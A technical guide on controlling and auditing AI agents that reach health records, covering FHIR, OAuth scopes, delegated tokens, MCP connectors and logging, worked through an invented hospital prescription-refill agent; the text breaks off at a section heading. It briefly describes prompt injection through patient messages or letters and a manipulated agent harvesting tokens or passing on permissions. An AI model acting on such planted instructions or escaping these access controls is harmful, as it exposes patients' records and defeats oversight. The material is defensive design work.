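# Using Data Standards to Control and Audit AI Agents in Health Care, Finance and Law

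## What the standards are and how an agent's request passes through them

An interoperability standard is a published agreement on how computer systems from different makers exchange information. It specifies which fields a record has, what each code means, and how one system requests data from another. Hospitals, banks and courts depend on these standards. Some also come with rules on who may request what, what the person concerned has agreed to, and what a system should log. Those rules were mostly written for ordinary software and its human users. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, can now send requests through the same interfaces. An overseer might therefore use the rules to limit what an agent reads or changes, and to find out afterwards what it did.

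### HL7 and FHIR

Of the three fields, health care has the most developed data standards, and most of them come from Health Level Seven International (HL7), a non-profit that writes specifications for others to implement in software. According to HL7's *The Global Authority on Healthcare Interoperability*, the organisation was founded in 1987 and is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It has more than 1,600 members from over 50 countries (HL7, 2025).

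Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is HL7's standard for exchanging health records over the web. HL7 describes its basic building block as the resource, which is one record of a fixed type. MITRE's *The FHIR Specification*, a guide for researchers, compares the resource types to blank paper forms, with separate forms for patients, allergies and conditions. In this comparison, each resource is a filled-in form. A laboratory result goes on an Observation form and a prescription on a MedicationRequest form.

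Many fields on these forms take a code from a shared list instead of a word. LOINC supplies codes for laboratory tests and measurements, SNOMED for clinical findings, and RxNorm for drugs. One clinic may write "creatinine" and another "serum creat.", but a program that looks for the LOINC code finds both. Not everything is coded, though. Each resource can also carry a text version for human readers, which HL7 provides as a fallback, and some resources hold entire clinical notes.

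FHIR also defines how to request a record over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Every request has a verb for the operation and an address that gives the type of record and often the individual record. The pattern below adapts the samples in *Building Requests*, a guide by the software vendor CareEvolution, to prescriptions.

| Operation | Request | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `GET /Patient/12345` | Returns one patient's details |
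| Search | `GET /MedicationRequest?patient=12345` | Returns that patient's prescriptions |
| Create | `POST /MedicationRequest` | Adds a new prescription |
| Update | `PUT /MedicationRequest/678` | Changes an existing prescription |

HL7 does not require a server to support every operation and resource type, but the server must publish a document, called a Capability Statement, listing those it does support. If a hospital's server does not support deletion, an agent cannot delete anything through it, whatever permissions the agent has.

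### An invented example: the refill agent

The example from here on is a made-up hospital that holds the records of 400,000 patients and runs an AI agent to handle 600 prescription renewal requests a day. For each request, the agent makes 12 reads (of data such as the patient's details, the expiring prescription, other current drugs, allergies, diagnoses and recent laboratory results) and one write, which creates the new MedicationRequest. These 13 calls per request add up to 7,800 calls a day, made up of 7,200 reads and 600 writes.

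On any one day, the agent needs the records of at most 600 patients, or 0.15% of the total, so permission to read every patient's chart would give it far more access than the job requires. A person who spent ten seconds on each call would need almost 22 hours to check one day's calls, so most of the checking has to happen by rule, and people can review only a small part of it.

### Access tokens and scopes

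FHIR relies on the hospital's separate security system to control who may send which request. HL7's *FHIR Security* states that FHIR "is not a security protocol". For permissions, HL7 recommends OAuth 2.0, a general internet standard. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice OAuth was meant to replace, in which a person gave an outside program her password so that it could fetch her data. The program could then reach everything she could reach, and she could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other program too. Under OAuth, the owner of the data approves the access, an authorization server issues the program its own credential, and the server with the data checks that credential before releasing anything.

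That credential is the access token, a string of characters that stands for a permission and usually expires after a short time. The permission is written as scopes, short texts that each name a kind of data and what the program may do with it. *FHIR Privacy and Security* (Moehrke, 2024), a set of slides by a co-chair of HL7's security group, gives examples in plain words, such as "read-only access to one med list". A program can ask for fewer rights than its user has. The refill agent's token could let it read prescriptions, allergies and laboratory results and create prescriptions, but not open billing records, even if the pharmacist who started the agent can. HL7's SMART App Launch specification defines how to write such scopes for FHIR.

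### From the model to the record and back

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn its output into a web request. Developers can write that software from scratch for each system, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call outside tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, later donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The announcement of the July 2026 version puts downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

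Suppose a patient asks for more of her blood pressure tablets. The agent's application, the MCP client, has already fetched a list of tools from an MCP server. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which formally defines the tool's inputs. The model picks a tool that searches for prescriptions and fills in the patient's number. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so an overseer can limit the agent's options before the model picks a tool. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. At 7,800 calls a day, nobody will read every confirmation request, but confirming only the 600 calls that write data, at half a minute each, would take five hours a day.

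Next, the MCP server turns the tool call into a FHIR request, in this case `GET /MedicationRequest?patient=12345`. One such connector, developed by Hari Kolasani and presented in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), links any MCP-compatible agent to any record system that supports FHIR Release 4. The connector's builder decides which operations exist as tools. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* (2025), for example, describes an open-source framework whose server offers operations such as reading and searching. If a hospital builds no tool for writing, the agent cannot change a record through that connector.

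The July 2026 version of MCP added two features that help an overseer. Requests over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between client and server can block a tool by name without reading the message body. A server can also pause a call by replying that it needs more input, and the client then sends the call again with the answer attached. The refill connector could use this to hold each new prescription until a pharmacist confirms it. But the answer comes back through the client, so the hospital has to trust the client to ask a person and not the model.

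I would not, on this evidence, rest the whole control on the connector.

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish between creating, reading, updating and deleting. It also reported that many keep no log or only a minimal one. The new version of MCP, released two months later, tightened the handling of credentials, but logging is still only a recommendation to clients.

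The connector attaches the access token, which the authorization server issued earlier, to the FHIR request. The overseer can also restrict the agent's access through that server, which can withhold a token, issue one with fewer scopes, or give it a short life. If the refill agent's tokens last five minutes and the server stops renewing them, the agent loses access within five minutes.

The request then reaches the enforcement point, the component on the data holder's side that allows or refuses it. This is the most important step, because a token has no effect until a component checks it. Moehrke lists servers that skip the check among the basic security failures. On such a server, an attacker with a read-only token could change another patient's medication. The check also has to cover more than the address in the request. A FHIR search can also include linked records, and a single batch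 can contain many operations, so HL7 advises implementers to consider each of them.

Hospitals can place the enforcement point in a separate security appliance in front of the FHIR server or in the server itself. Health Intersections' *Security Appliances and FHIR Servers* (2019) reports that most real applications build it into the server. One reason is that if the appliance does all the checking, the server does not have the user's identity and cannot record it in the log.

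If the enforcement point approves the request, the server returns the prescriptions. If it refuses, the server may return a "forbidden" error, reply "not found", or report success with zero results. HL7 includes the last two because they protect the patient's privacy by not revealing whether a record exists. But they are hazardous for an agent. If the refill agent searches for allergies and gets an empty list, it cannot tell whether the patient has no recorded allergies or the agent is not allowed to see them. A hospital would do better to send a known agent the "forbidden" error.

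Finally, the server writes a log entry, for which FHIR has a resource type called AuditEvent. The connector and the client can each keep a log as well. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), written for an association of health record vendors and a physicians' committee, argues that an agent's steps happen too fast for anyone to watch, so "the record itself becomes the supervision mechanism". It adds that essentially every certified health record product already has audit logging.

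### Why typed requests suit rules, and where rules stop

All of this depends on software being able to sort requests without interpreting them. In `POST /MedicationRequest`, the first word is the operation and the second is the type of record. The attached form contains the drug as a code and the dose as a number. Software can therefore enforce a rule such as "this agent may create prescriptions for the drugs on this list, and may not create referrals" just by comparing the request with the rule. HL7 points out that FHIR fits the usual models of access control because its resource types are the objects, and creating, reading, updating and deleting are the permissions.

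Rules are harder to apply to a free-text instruction, such as "sort out her tablets and see if anything else is due", than to a FHIR request, because a person or another model must first work out which actions it implies. A mouse click is worse, since it is only a position on a screen, and the same position may be "cancel" on one page and "sign order" on the next. FHIR partly shares the problem because some resources contain notes. A rule can easily decide whether the agent may open a clinical note, but not which sentences in it the agent should see.

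A request can also satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks from real consultations between doctors, to carry out through FHIR requests on a test server. The best of 12 models completed 46% of them. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so that figure is a poor guide to the newest agents, but the kinds of error are still informative. About half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning. In a close comparison of two of the strongest models, the agents seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In other cases an agent wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. Access rules can't catch a missing order, though a limit on doses would catch some bad prescriptions.

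The other weakness is that the enforcement point checks only the requests that pass through it, and much of the work that hospitals want to give agents is done partly in other systems. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect early agents to be most useful in jobs such as referrals and insurers' approvals, where staff now move between health record screens, insurers' websites and scheduling systems. An agent that works through those screens with a staff member's login, as a computer-use agent does, may never send a FHIR request of its own, in which case the scopes on its token do not limit what it does.

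## Giving the agent an identity and a delegated permission

Scopes limit what a caller may do, but an overseer also needs to know who is calling and on whose authority. Suppose 30 of the 600 daily renewal requests come from Dr. Lee's patients. The hospital can let the refill agent use her access token, give it a service account, or give it its own identity plus a permission she delegates.

If the agent reuses Dr. Lee's token, the FHIR server can check only what Dr. Lee may do. At 13 calls per request, the agent adds 390 entries a day to the log under her name, with nothing to distinguish them from the entries for her own work. If the agent opens the wrong chart, the log shows that she opened it. The hospital also can't cancel the token without interrupting her work.

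A service account is a login that belongs to a program. If the refill agent has one, the server can verify that a request comes from the agent and apply limits to it alone. But the requests don't identify a doctor, so the server can't restrict the agent to Dr. Lee's patients when it works for Dr. Lee. The account needs access to the records of anyone who might ask for a renewal, potentially all 400,000 patients, and a thief with its key would have the same access.

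A delegated token names both the agent and the doctor, so the server can refuse a request if either of them lacks the right to make it. But it also puts Dr. Lee's name on prescriptions she may never have seen. If she approved the agent at 8 a.m., the token is evidence that she let it act, but not that she agreed to a particular prescription at 2 p.m.

| Arrangement | What the data holder can check | What the log shows | How it fails |
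|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's token | Dr. Lee's rights | "Dr. Lee" | The agent's mistakes look like hers |
| Service account | The agent's rights | "Refill agent" | Broad access, and no responsible clinician |
| Delegated token | The rights of both | "Refill agent, for Dr. Lee" | Her approval may be only nominal |

A service account still suits work that no particular person requested, such as a nightly count of prescriptions about to expire. For renewals, the delegated token is worth the extra set-up.

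### How Token Exchange produces a delegated token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes the method. The document is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. For the refill agent, the method would work as follows.

1. Dr. Lee logs in and approves the agent. The authorization server gives the agent's application a token that represents her. An optional field in that token, `may_act`, can name the refill agent as a party that may act for her.
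2. The application sends two tokens back to the authorization server, Dr. Lee's as the `subject_token` and the agent's own as the `actor_token`. It adds the scopes it wants and the server where it will use them.
3. The authorization server authenticates the application, validates both tokens and applies the hospital's policy, including `may_act`.
4. If everything is in order, the authorization server issues a new token and tells the application how long it will last.
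5. The application attaches the new token to its FHIR requests.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text of named fields, or claims, with the issuer's digital signature. Decoded, the refill agent's could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://fhir.hospital.example",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900,
  "sub": "dr-lee",
  "scope": "patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs patient/MedicationRequest.crs",
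  "act": { "sub": "refill-agent" }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the hospital's authorization server, and the audience (`aud`) is the only server that should accept the token. The two times are 300 seconds apart, so the token lasts five minutes. The scopes let the agent read and search allergies, and create, read and search prescriptions. The subject (`sub`) is Dr. Lee, whose authority the agent is using, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent.

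The new token can easily lack that last line, the `act` claim. If the application leaves out the `actor_token`, the server cannot tell the agent from Dr. Lee, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Even when the application supplies both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new token will name both the agent and Dr. Lee. A hospital should therefore check a few decoded live tokens for the `act` claim before relying on it.

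Step 1 is awkward too, because renewal requests arrive when Dr. Lee is asleep or on holiday. For such cases, the standard allows a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The best way to handle a user's absence for agents is unsettled. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Paul Carlton presented a way to give programs access to an absent user's data without refresh tokens, and much of the discussion was about which working group should take it on.

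### Proving which software is calling

In step 3, the authorization server must verify that the caller is the refill agent's application. SMART Backend Services, the part of HL7's SMART specifications for programs that run without a logged-in user, uses a pair of cryptographic keys for this. The application keeps the private key, and the data holder registers the matching public key. For each token request, the application creates a small JWT, called the client assertion, and signs it with the private key. A shared password could also identify the application, but anyone who copied it could pose as the agent.

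SMART Permission Tickets' *Permission Ticket Architecture* (2026), a draft for sharing health records between organisations, includes a decoded client assertion. The assertion contains the application's identifier as both issuer and subject, the address of the data holder's token endpoint as the audience, a unique number, and an expiry time five minutes after issue. The audience keeps a dishonest server from reusing the assertion elsewhere, and the unique number lets the intended server detect a second use.

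Someone still has to register the public key with each data holder. This takes a few minutes for one agent at one hospital, but an agent that collects records from 50 hospitals would need 50 registrations. Unified Data Access Profiles (UDAP) replace these with certificates. The application attaches to its assertion a chain of certificates that leads back to an authority the data holder already trusts. The data holder verifies the chain and can compare the name in the certificate with the name the application gives. The data holder can then recognise software it has never dealt with.

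Both methods identify which organisation's software holds a key, but not which language model the software runs or what instructions the model has. If ten agents share one application and one key, neither method can distinguish between them.

### The IETF draft on AI agents

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, draft of July 2026) addresses that last problem. It treats an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program, and applies existing standards to it. Every agent must have exactly one identifier, a web-style address such as `spiffe://hospital.example/refill-agent`, and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, the hospital's systems can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on.

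Credentials should be short-lived and must have an expiry time. Static API keys are fixed strings that a developer pastes into a program's settings. The draft calls them an "antipattern" because they carry no identity, they often last for years, and anyone who finds one can use it.

The draft also forbids giving the language model access to credentials. An attacker can hide instructions in text the model reads, such as a patient's message or a scanned letter. This technique, called prompt injection, could otherwise make the model reveal a token. In the refill agent's case, the connector would add the token after the model has chosen a tool, so the token never appears in the model's input. Bu, in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, adds that the component holding the credentials can apply a narrower policy of its own even when an attacker has manipulated the model. That policy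 matters because a model that can't see the token can still send the connector a request to use it for the wrong prescription.

In MCP's confirmation step, the hospital has to trust the client to ask a person. The draft also requires the authorization server to make the final decision, so a click on "approve" in the agent's own window is not enough. The server can get Dr. Lee's answer by sending a notification to her phone. The agent never handles the answer, so it cannot invent one. The draft acknowledges that the protocol it suggests for this does not fit well when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

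Proposals still differ on how a token should name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identifier in a claim named `client_id` and the user in `sub`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) instead favours an `act` claim that gives both the agent's name and the organisation that assigned it, because `client_id` identifies a registered application, and one registration may cover several agents. The two approaches identify the same agent if a hospital registers each agent separately, but the difference matters more on a platform that hosts thousands of agents. For such platforms, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an author at Anthropic, proposes giving each agent an identifier that the platform never assigns to another, since a reused identifier in a log from March might belong to a different agent by June.

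None of this is a finished standard. The version of July 6, 2026 is a working draft. According to the IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues, a working group on software identity, WIMSE, has since adopted it and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Support was broad but not unanimous. One participant at the IETF (2026) meeting in June backed the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how they fit together. Another objected in July that the draft conflates definitions. Lombardo argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has the standards it needs and only has to assemble them. But the OAuth group is less settled. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September about whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold for agents.

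### Permission Tickets: carrying a permission between hospitals

A delegated token works where one authorization server knows the doctor, the agent and the records. Suppose instead that the patient who wants her blood pressure tablets asks her own AI agent to collect her allergy records from three other clinics. Normally, she would have to log in and approve access at each clinic separately. SMART Permission Tickets, a draft dated August 5, 2026, would let her approve access once for all three.

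The ticket is a signed JWT. Its issuer is an organisation that has verified the patient's identity and what she agreed to. The subject is the patient, with the name, date of birth and identifiers that a clinic needs to find her record, whereas the subject of the refill agent's token is the doctor whose authority the agent uses. The requester is the person or organisation that the permission is for. The ticket omits the requester when the patient asks for her own data. If her daughter asked on her behalf, the ticket would include the daughter's name and her authority, such as a power of attorney.

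Another part of the ticket limits access, here to reading and searching allergy records. A clinic that does not understand or cannot enforce one of these limits must reject the whole ticket. The ticket can also be bound to one client, through either a fingerprint of the client's key or the client's identity in a trust framework (a group of organisations with shared rules for membership). The draft requires this binding when individuals seek access, so a thief who copied this patient's ticket could not redeem it without the application's private key.

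To redeem the ticket, the agent's application sends it to a clinic through Token Exchange, together with a client assertion. The clinic checks the application, the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the binding and whether the issuer has revoked the ticket. It then looks for the patient and refuses the request unless it finds exactly one match. The clinic grants only access that falls within the scopes the application asked for, the limits in the ticket, what the application is eligible for, the rules for that type of ticket, and the clinic's own policy. The application receives an ordinary access token that works only at that clinic. The agent can present the same ticket at the other two clinics.

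Each revocable ticket has a position on a published list, and the issuer cancels the ticket by changing one bit there. A clinic that cannot determine a ticket's status must refuse it. The draft also recommends giving the patient a web address where she can revoke the ticket without relying on the app, which is sensible when she wants to stop the app itself.

Revoking the ticket does not always stop the agent immediately, though, because a clinic may keep a recent copy of the list, and access tokens it has already issued remain valid until they expire. If a clinic refreshes its copy every ten minutes and its tokens last five, the agent could keep reading for almost 15 minutes. Anyone who holds one of those tokens can also use it unless the clinic adds protection, because the binding covers only the ticket.

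Refresh tokens could make the delay much longer. In June, *Continuation Credentials* (Mandel, 2026) proposed that a clinic should check the original ticket's status before accepting any refresh token that lasts longer than the ticket. The August draft includes a simpler version of that rule.

The draft has four ticket types, two for patients and people acting for them and two for insurers. None fits a doctor's agent that requests a patient's records from another hospital, so the refill agent would still need Token Exchange inside its own hospital and some other arrangement outside it.

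### Should an agent have to identify itself as one?

The SMART Permission Tickets draft does not distinguish between software that a person is operating and software that acts autonomously. Under the draft, whether an AI agent may register and redeem tickets is "an admission decision for ...". None of the draft's three open questions concerns AI agents.

There are reasons to leave agents unmarked. The limits in a ticket bind any client, so a clinic that lets an agent read only allergies has limited what it can see, whether or not the clinic knows that the client is an agent. Agents are also hard to define. The refill agent is partly human-driven if a pharmacist confirms every prescription it drafts, but the same application might run unattended an hour later. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring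 theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, and asks what it would mean for the people they act for. With a marker, every clinic would know that the patient uses an AI agent. If clinics then gave agents less access, a patient who relies on one because of a disability would get less of her own record.

Without a marker that identifies software as an agent, a clinic cannot apply a rule to agents it has not encountered before. It might want to limit how many records an agent opens in an hour, or to count how much of the clinic's traffic came from agents. If each trust framework decides for itself whether and how to mark agents, the same agent could be identified as an agent in one network and look like an ordinary app in another.

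McGuinness's draft recommends, but does not require, a label in the `act` claim that gives the caller's type, such as `ai_agent`. A server whose rules depend on the type of caller must treat an unlabelled caller as unclassified, and should apply its stricter policy for unknown types. This removes the advantage of omitting the label, but an agent could still benefit from a false one, so the label has to come from whoever registered the agent, not from the agent itself.

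A mandatory marker of that kind seems worth its drawbacks for clients that a data holder knows only through a trust framework. A hospital that registered the refill agent itself already knows that it is an agent. The marker would belong in the client's registration rather than the ticket, because some tickets have no binding and their issuers may not know which software will redeem them. A marker in the ticket could also go unnoticed, because data holders ignore most claims they do not recognise. If it were instead one of the ticket's access limits, every data holder that had not yet implemented it would have to reject the ticket.

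### When the agent hands work to other agents

Many agents split a task among sub-agents. The refill agent might start one sub-agent to read laboratory results and another to look for drug interactions. It is easiest to let them all use the refill agent's credentials, but the data holder then sees every request as coming from the agent in charge, as Karthik Rampalli told the IETF's WIMSE group in July. If the laboratory sub-agent starts reading clinical notes, the log records the refill agent as the reader, and the hospital cannot cut off the sub-agent without also cutting off the refill agent.

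The alternative is a new exchange at each step. The refill agent's application trades its token for one that names the laboratory sub-agent, and the `act` claim grows inwards:

```json
"sub": "dr-lee",
"act": {
  "sub": "lab-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "refill-agent" }
}
```

The outer name identifies the agent now making the request, and the inner name identifies the agent that called it. Dr. Lee remains the subject.

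Permissions should narrow each time an agent delegates to a sub-agent. The laboratory sub-agent needs to read one patient's Observation records for perhaps a minute. The interaction sub-agent needs to read her prescriptions and allergies. Neither needs to create anything, so the right to write a prescription stays with the refill agent. At each step, the new token should grant only the permissions that the calling agent holds, the sub-agent requests and the hospital allows that sub-agent. The authorization server has to calculate this itself, because an agent controlled by an attacker could pass on every permission it has.

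In Token Exchange, Jones and colleagues allow a new token to carry narrower permissions than the old one, but leave the decision to each server's policy. They also require a data holder to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. A hospital that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because a suspect agent appears earlier in the chain. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard also has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. Their draft defines six ways to do so. Until something like it is in use, an investigator should treat the list of earlier actors as a possibly incomplete record kept by earlier servers.

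For the last step, inside the connector, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a transaction token, which is valid for one transaction with fixed details. If the details included the dose and quantity, a token for 28 tablets would not work for 280. They also warn against letting a tool pass on the access token it receives, because an attacker who found a copy in a log file or crash report could do everything the agent was allowed to do.

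Chains also slow down revocation. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Dr. Lee's token does not automatically cancel the ones that came from it. Suppose each token lasts five minutes and each agent makes its exchange just before its token expires. Three tokens in a row then last almost 15 minutes, even if Dr. Lee withdrew her approval in the first minute. A hospital can prevent this by ensuring that no token expires later than the one it came from, and by checking at every exchange that her approval still stands. Both measures work only if the hospital runs the authorization server at every step. There is no agreed method yet for chains that cross into another organisation. A draft for the IETF's WIMSE group lists the requirements for one but does not specify a solution.

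## Limiting which records the agent can read and change

A token that names both Dr. Lee and the refill agent identifies who is making a request, and its scopes limit what the agent can request. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, currently at version 2.2.0, defines how to write these scopes for FHIR.

### The parts of a scope

The scope `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` lets a program read and search one patient's laboratory results. It has four parts:

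- `patient` is the level, and here it means one patient's records. The alternatives are `user`, for whatever the logged-in user can open, and `system`, for whatever the server's policy for that program allows when no user is involved.
- `Observation` is the resource type. An asterisk in its place means every type.
- `rs` gives the operations. The letters are `c` for create, `r` for read, `u` for update, `d` for delete and `s` for search.
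- `?category=laboratory` is an optional filter in the form of a FHIR search. (In a real scope, the address of the code list comes before the word "laboratory".)

The letters must appear in the order c, r, u, d, s. HL7 set this rule because version 1 scopes ended in `.read` or `.write`, and a server might otherwise take `.read` to mean `r` and `d` and allow deletions. Servers that still accept the old forms should treat `.read` as `.rs` and `.write` as `.cud`, so an old write scope includes the right to delete.

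An asterisk also covers types of data that the server adds later. In HL7's example, a patient gives an app access to everything on a server that holds only her personal details. If the server later adds genetic data, the app can read that too.

Scopes set an upper limit on what an agent can access, and the user's own permissions can restrict it further. If Dr. Lee cannot open psychiatric notes, an agent with `user/*.cruds` cannot open them on her behalf either. Neither SMART nor FHIR has a way to describe users' underlying permissions, so each hospital sets them in its own system.

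An authorization server may also grant different access from what the program requested. HL7's list of possible replies to a request for one patient's allergies includes read and write access to her whole chart. A hospital should set the agent's maximum scopes when it registers the agent, and then check what the live tokens contain.

### What American servers have to support

How much of this a hospital can use depends on its record system. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for these systems. According to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*, the vast majority of American record systems are certified because the government gives health systems a financial incentive to use certified products.

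The certification rules are slightly behind HL7's SMART releases. eCFR's *§ 170.215 Application Programming Interface Standards* names SMART 2.0.0, and its approval of version 1.0.0 expired on January 1, 2026. Developers may voluntarily adopt the newer standards in ONC's *Standards Version Advancement Process Approved Standards for 2026* (2026), but that list includes no later SMART release.

ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* requires support for filtering only by category, and only for two resource types, Condition (diagnoses and health concerns) and Observation. HL7's 2021 draft *Scopes and Launch Context* would have required category filters for every resource type that has categories. The certification test software has included filtered scopes since 2024, according to MITRE's *Inferno Tech Talk* (2024).

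ONC's certification criterion covers reading records and explicitly excludes creating or changing them. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, part of the US Core guide to minimum American requirements, requires scopes for 24 resource types, all ending in `rs`, for read and search. The refill agent can therefore create prescriptions only if the hospital's vendor chooses to support it.

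This may change. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC cut 14 of its 60 certification criteria in October and revised another seven. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), lists a plan to "move beyond read-only interactions" among its future priorities and mentions MCP as a newer standard that developers could combine with FHIR.

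Vendors' documentation shows that the available scopes can be coarse. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes* describes the old `.read` and `.write` forms. With only those, the refill agent would need `MedicationRequest.write`, which would also let it change and delete prescriptions. Medplum's *smart scopes* lists `patient/*.rs` and `user/*.cruds`, which cover every resource type, but also gives the narrower `patient/Observation.r` as an example.

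When patients connect their own agents, certified servers must let them choose access by resource type, but HL7 warns that people often accept every scope if they see a "select all" option. Certified systems must also be able to issue refresh tokens that last at least three months, though hospitals may set their own period. An agent with a three-month refresh token could keep replacing its five-minute access tokens for that whole period unless someone revoked the refresh token.

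### The refill agent's scopes, line by line

Five scopes cover the refill agent's 12 reads and one write:

```
patient/Patient.r
patient/MedicationRequest.crs
patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
patient/Condition.rs?category=problem-list-item
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
```

| Scope | What the agent needs it for | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `Patient.r` | Confirming the name and date of birth | Reading her address and phone number |
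| `MedicationRequest.crs` | Reading current drugs, creating the renewal | Reading old prescriptions, prescribing any drug at any dose |
| `AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Checking for allergies | Very little |
| `Condition.rs`, problem list | Finding diagnoses that rule out the drug | Reading unrelated diagnoses, such as depression |
| `Observation.rs`, laboratory | Checking kidney function and potassium | Reading an HIV or pregnancy test |

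Without `u` or `d`, the agent cannot change or delete an existing prescription. It also has no scope for clinical notes (DocumentReference) or for referrals and test orders (ServiceRequest).

The laboratory scope is the easiest to narrow. If the agent needs only creatinine and potassium, the hospital could use one scope per test, such as `patient/Observation.rs?code=2160-0` for creatinine. The grammar allows this, but certified servers have to support only the category filter. HL7 also warns that long lists of scopes can make a token too large, and its 2021 draft mentions a limit of 8 kB on some web servers. Written in full, each of these scopes takes about 50 characters, so a dozen would fit easily.

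How well a filter limits access depends on how the records are labeled. US Core notes that a category scope covers every record in that category, including those that also belong to other categories. If a laboratory files a drug test as both a laboratory result and social history, the refill agent can read it even if its scope covers only one of those categories.

None of the five lines identifies the patient. HL7 describes scopes as "all about what and not who", and the authorization server ties the token to one patient separately. In an ordinary launch, this is the patient whose chart the clinician has open, or one the user picks. The refill agent runs without a user present, so the hospital's software has to identify the patient from the renewal request. The model should not choose the patient, because a manipulated model could then collect tokens for one patient after another. Before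 issuing a token, the authorization server should check that the patient has an open renewal request.

With that check in place, the agent can reach at most 600 patients' records a day. A thief with one of its tokens can reach one patient's records for up to five minutes. A token with `system/*.rs` could give access to the records of all 400,000 of the hospital's patients. HL7 uses that scope as its example for bulk export of everything on a server, so a thief might be able to download the records all at once. A `user` token gives access to every chart Dr. Lee can open. That may be only her own patients' charts, but it includes all 400,000 patients' charts if the hospital lets doctors open any chart in an emergency.

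### Limits that scopes cannot express

A scope cannot specify a maximum dose, a limit on the number of calls, an order of steps or a reason. HL7 gives the example of an app that adds blood pressure readings. The app needs `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add any other kind of observation. Similarly, `MedicationRequest.c` lets an agent request a repeat of blood pressure tablets, but also ten times the usual dose of an opioid.

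The hospital can fill this gap with a server rule that examines the contents of the request. For the refill agent, the server might accept a new prescription only if the patient already has one for the same drug, strength and frequency, and the new quantity is no larger. The rule would not apply to Dr. Lee's own prescriptions. HL7 allows such rules, since a server may refuse a write that the scopes appear to permit.

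The rule works only if software can compare the fields. In PhysicianBench, a set of 100 clinical tasks from Liu and colleagues, the tool for creating prescriptions took the dose as a number but the frequency as text. A rule that checked only the number could not distinguish 10 mg "once a day" from 10 mg "four times a day". To prevent this, the hospital can write a profile, which is a list of extra requirements for a resource type, and have the server reject any request that does not meet them. The profile for this agent could require a code for the drug and numbers for both dose and frequency.

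This kind of validation checks a record's form, not whether its contents make sense. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran HL7's validator on the source records of 225 synthetic patients and on 1,800 altered versions of their charts. The validator reported no errors, but they caution that a valid record can still be clinically implausible.

Agents that update records need a version check as well. Suppose the hospital let the refill agent edit existing prescriptions. The agent reads one at 2:00, Dr. Lee lowers the dose at 2:01, and at 2:02 the agent sends back its edited copy with the old dose. If the agent has to include the version number it read, the server can detect the change and refuse the update. This doesn't help with new prescriptions, which have no earlier version. For those, the renewal rule should look up the old prescription when the agent writes the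 new one, in case Dr. Lee has just stopped it.

The agent's 7,200 daily reads could be 12 reads for each of 600 patients or one read for each of 7,200, so a hospital that uses a `system` token should limit the number of different patients as well as the number of calls. With patient-level tokens, it could allow 30 calls and one new prescription per token. Liu and colleagues' test software also stopped an agent that made the same call five times in a row with the same result. That check was part of the agent's own software, so a hospital that wants to rely on it should repeat it on the server.

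To enforce an order of steps, such as reading the allergies before prescribing, the server has to keep track of earlier requests. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026), who works at an AI vendor, argues that existing policy engines judge each request on its own and so miss harmful sequences of permitted requests. Tallam proposes a component that follows the whole session. A prototype of its core reaches each decision in under ten microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark. With a similar component, the hospital's server could refuse a new prescription unless the same token had already fetched the allergy list. An accepted prescription would then show that the agent's software had received the list, but not that the model had considered it.

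Scopes also leave out why the agent wants the data and whether the patient has refused, which are matters for consent rules.

### Letting the agent propose and a clinician decide

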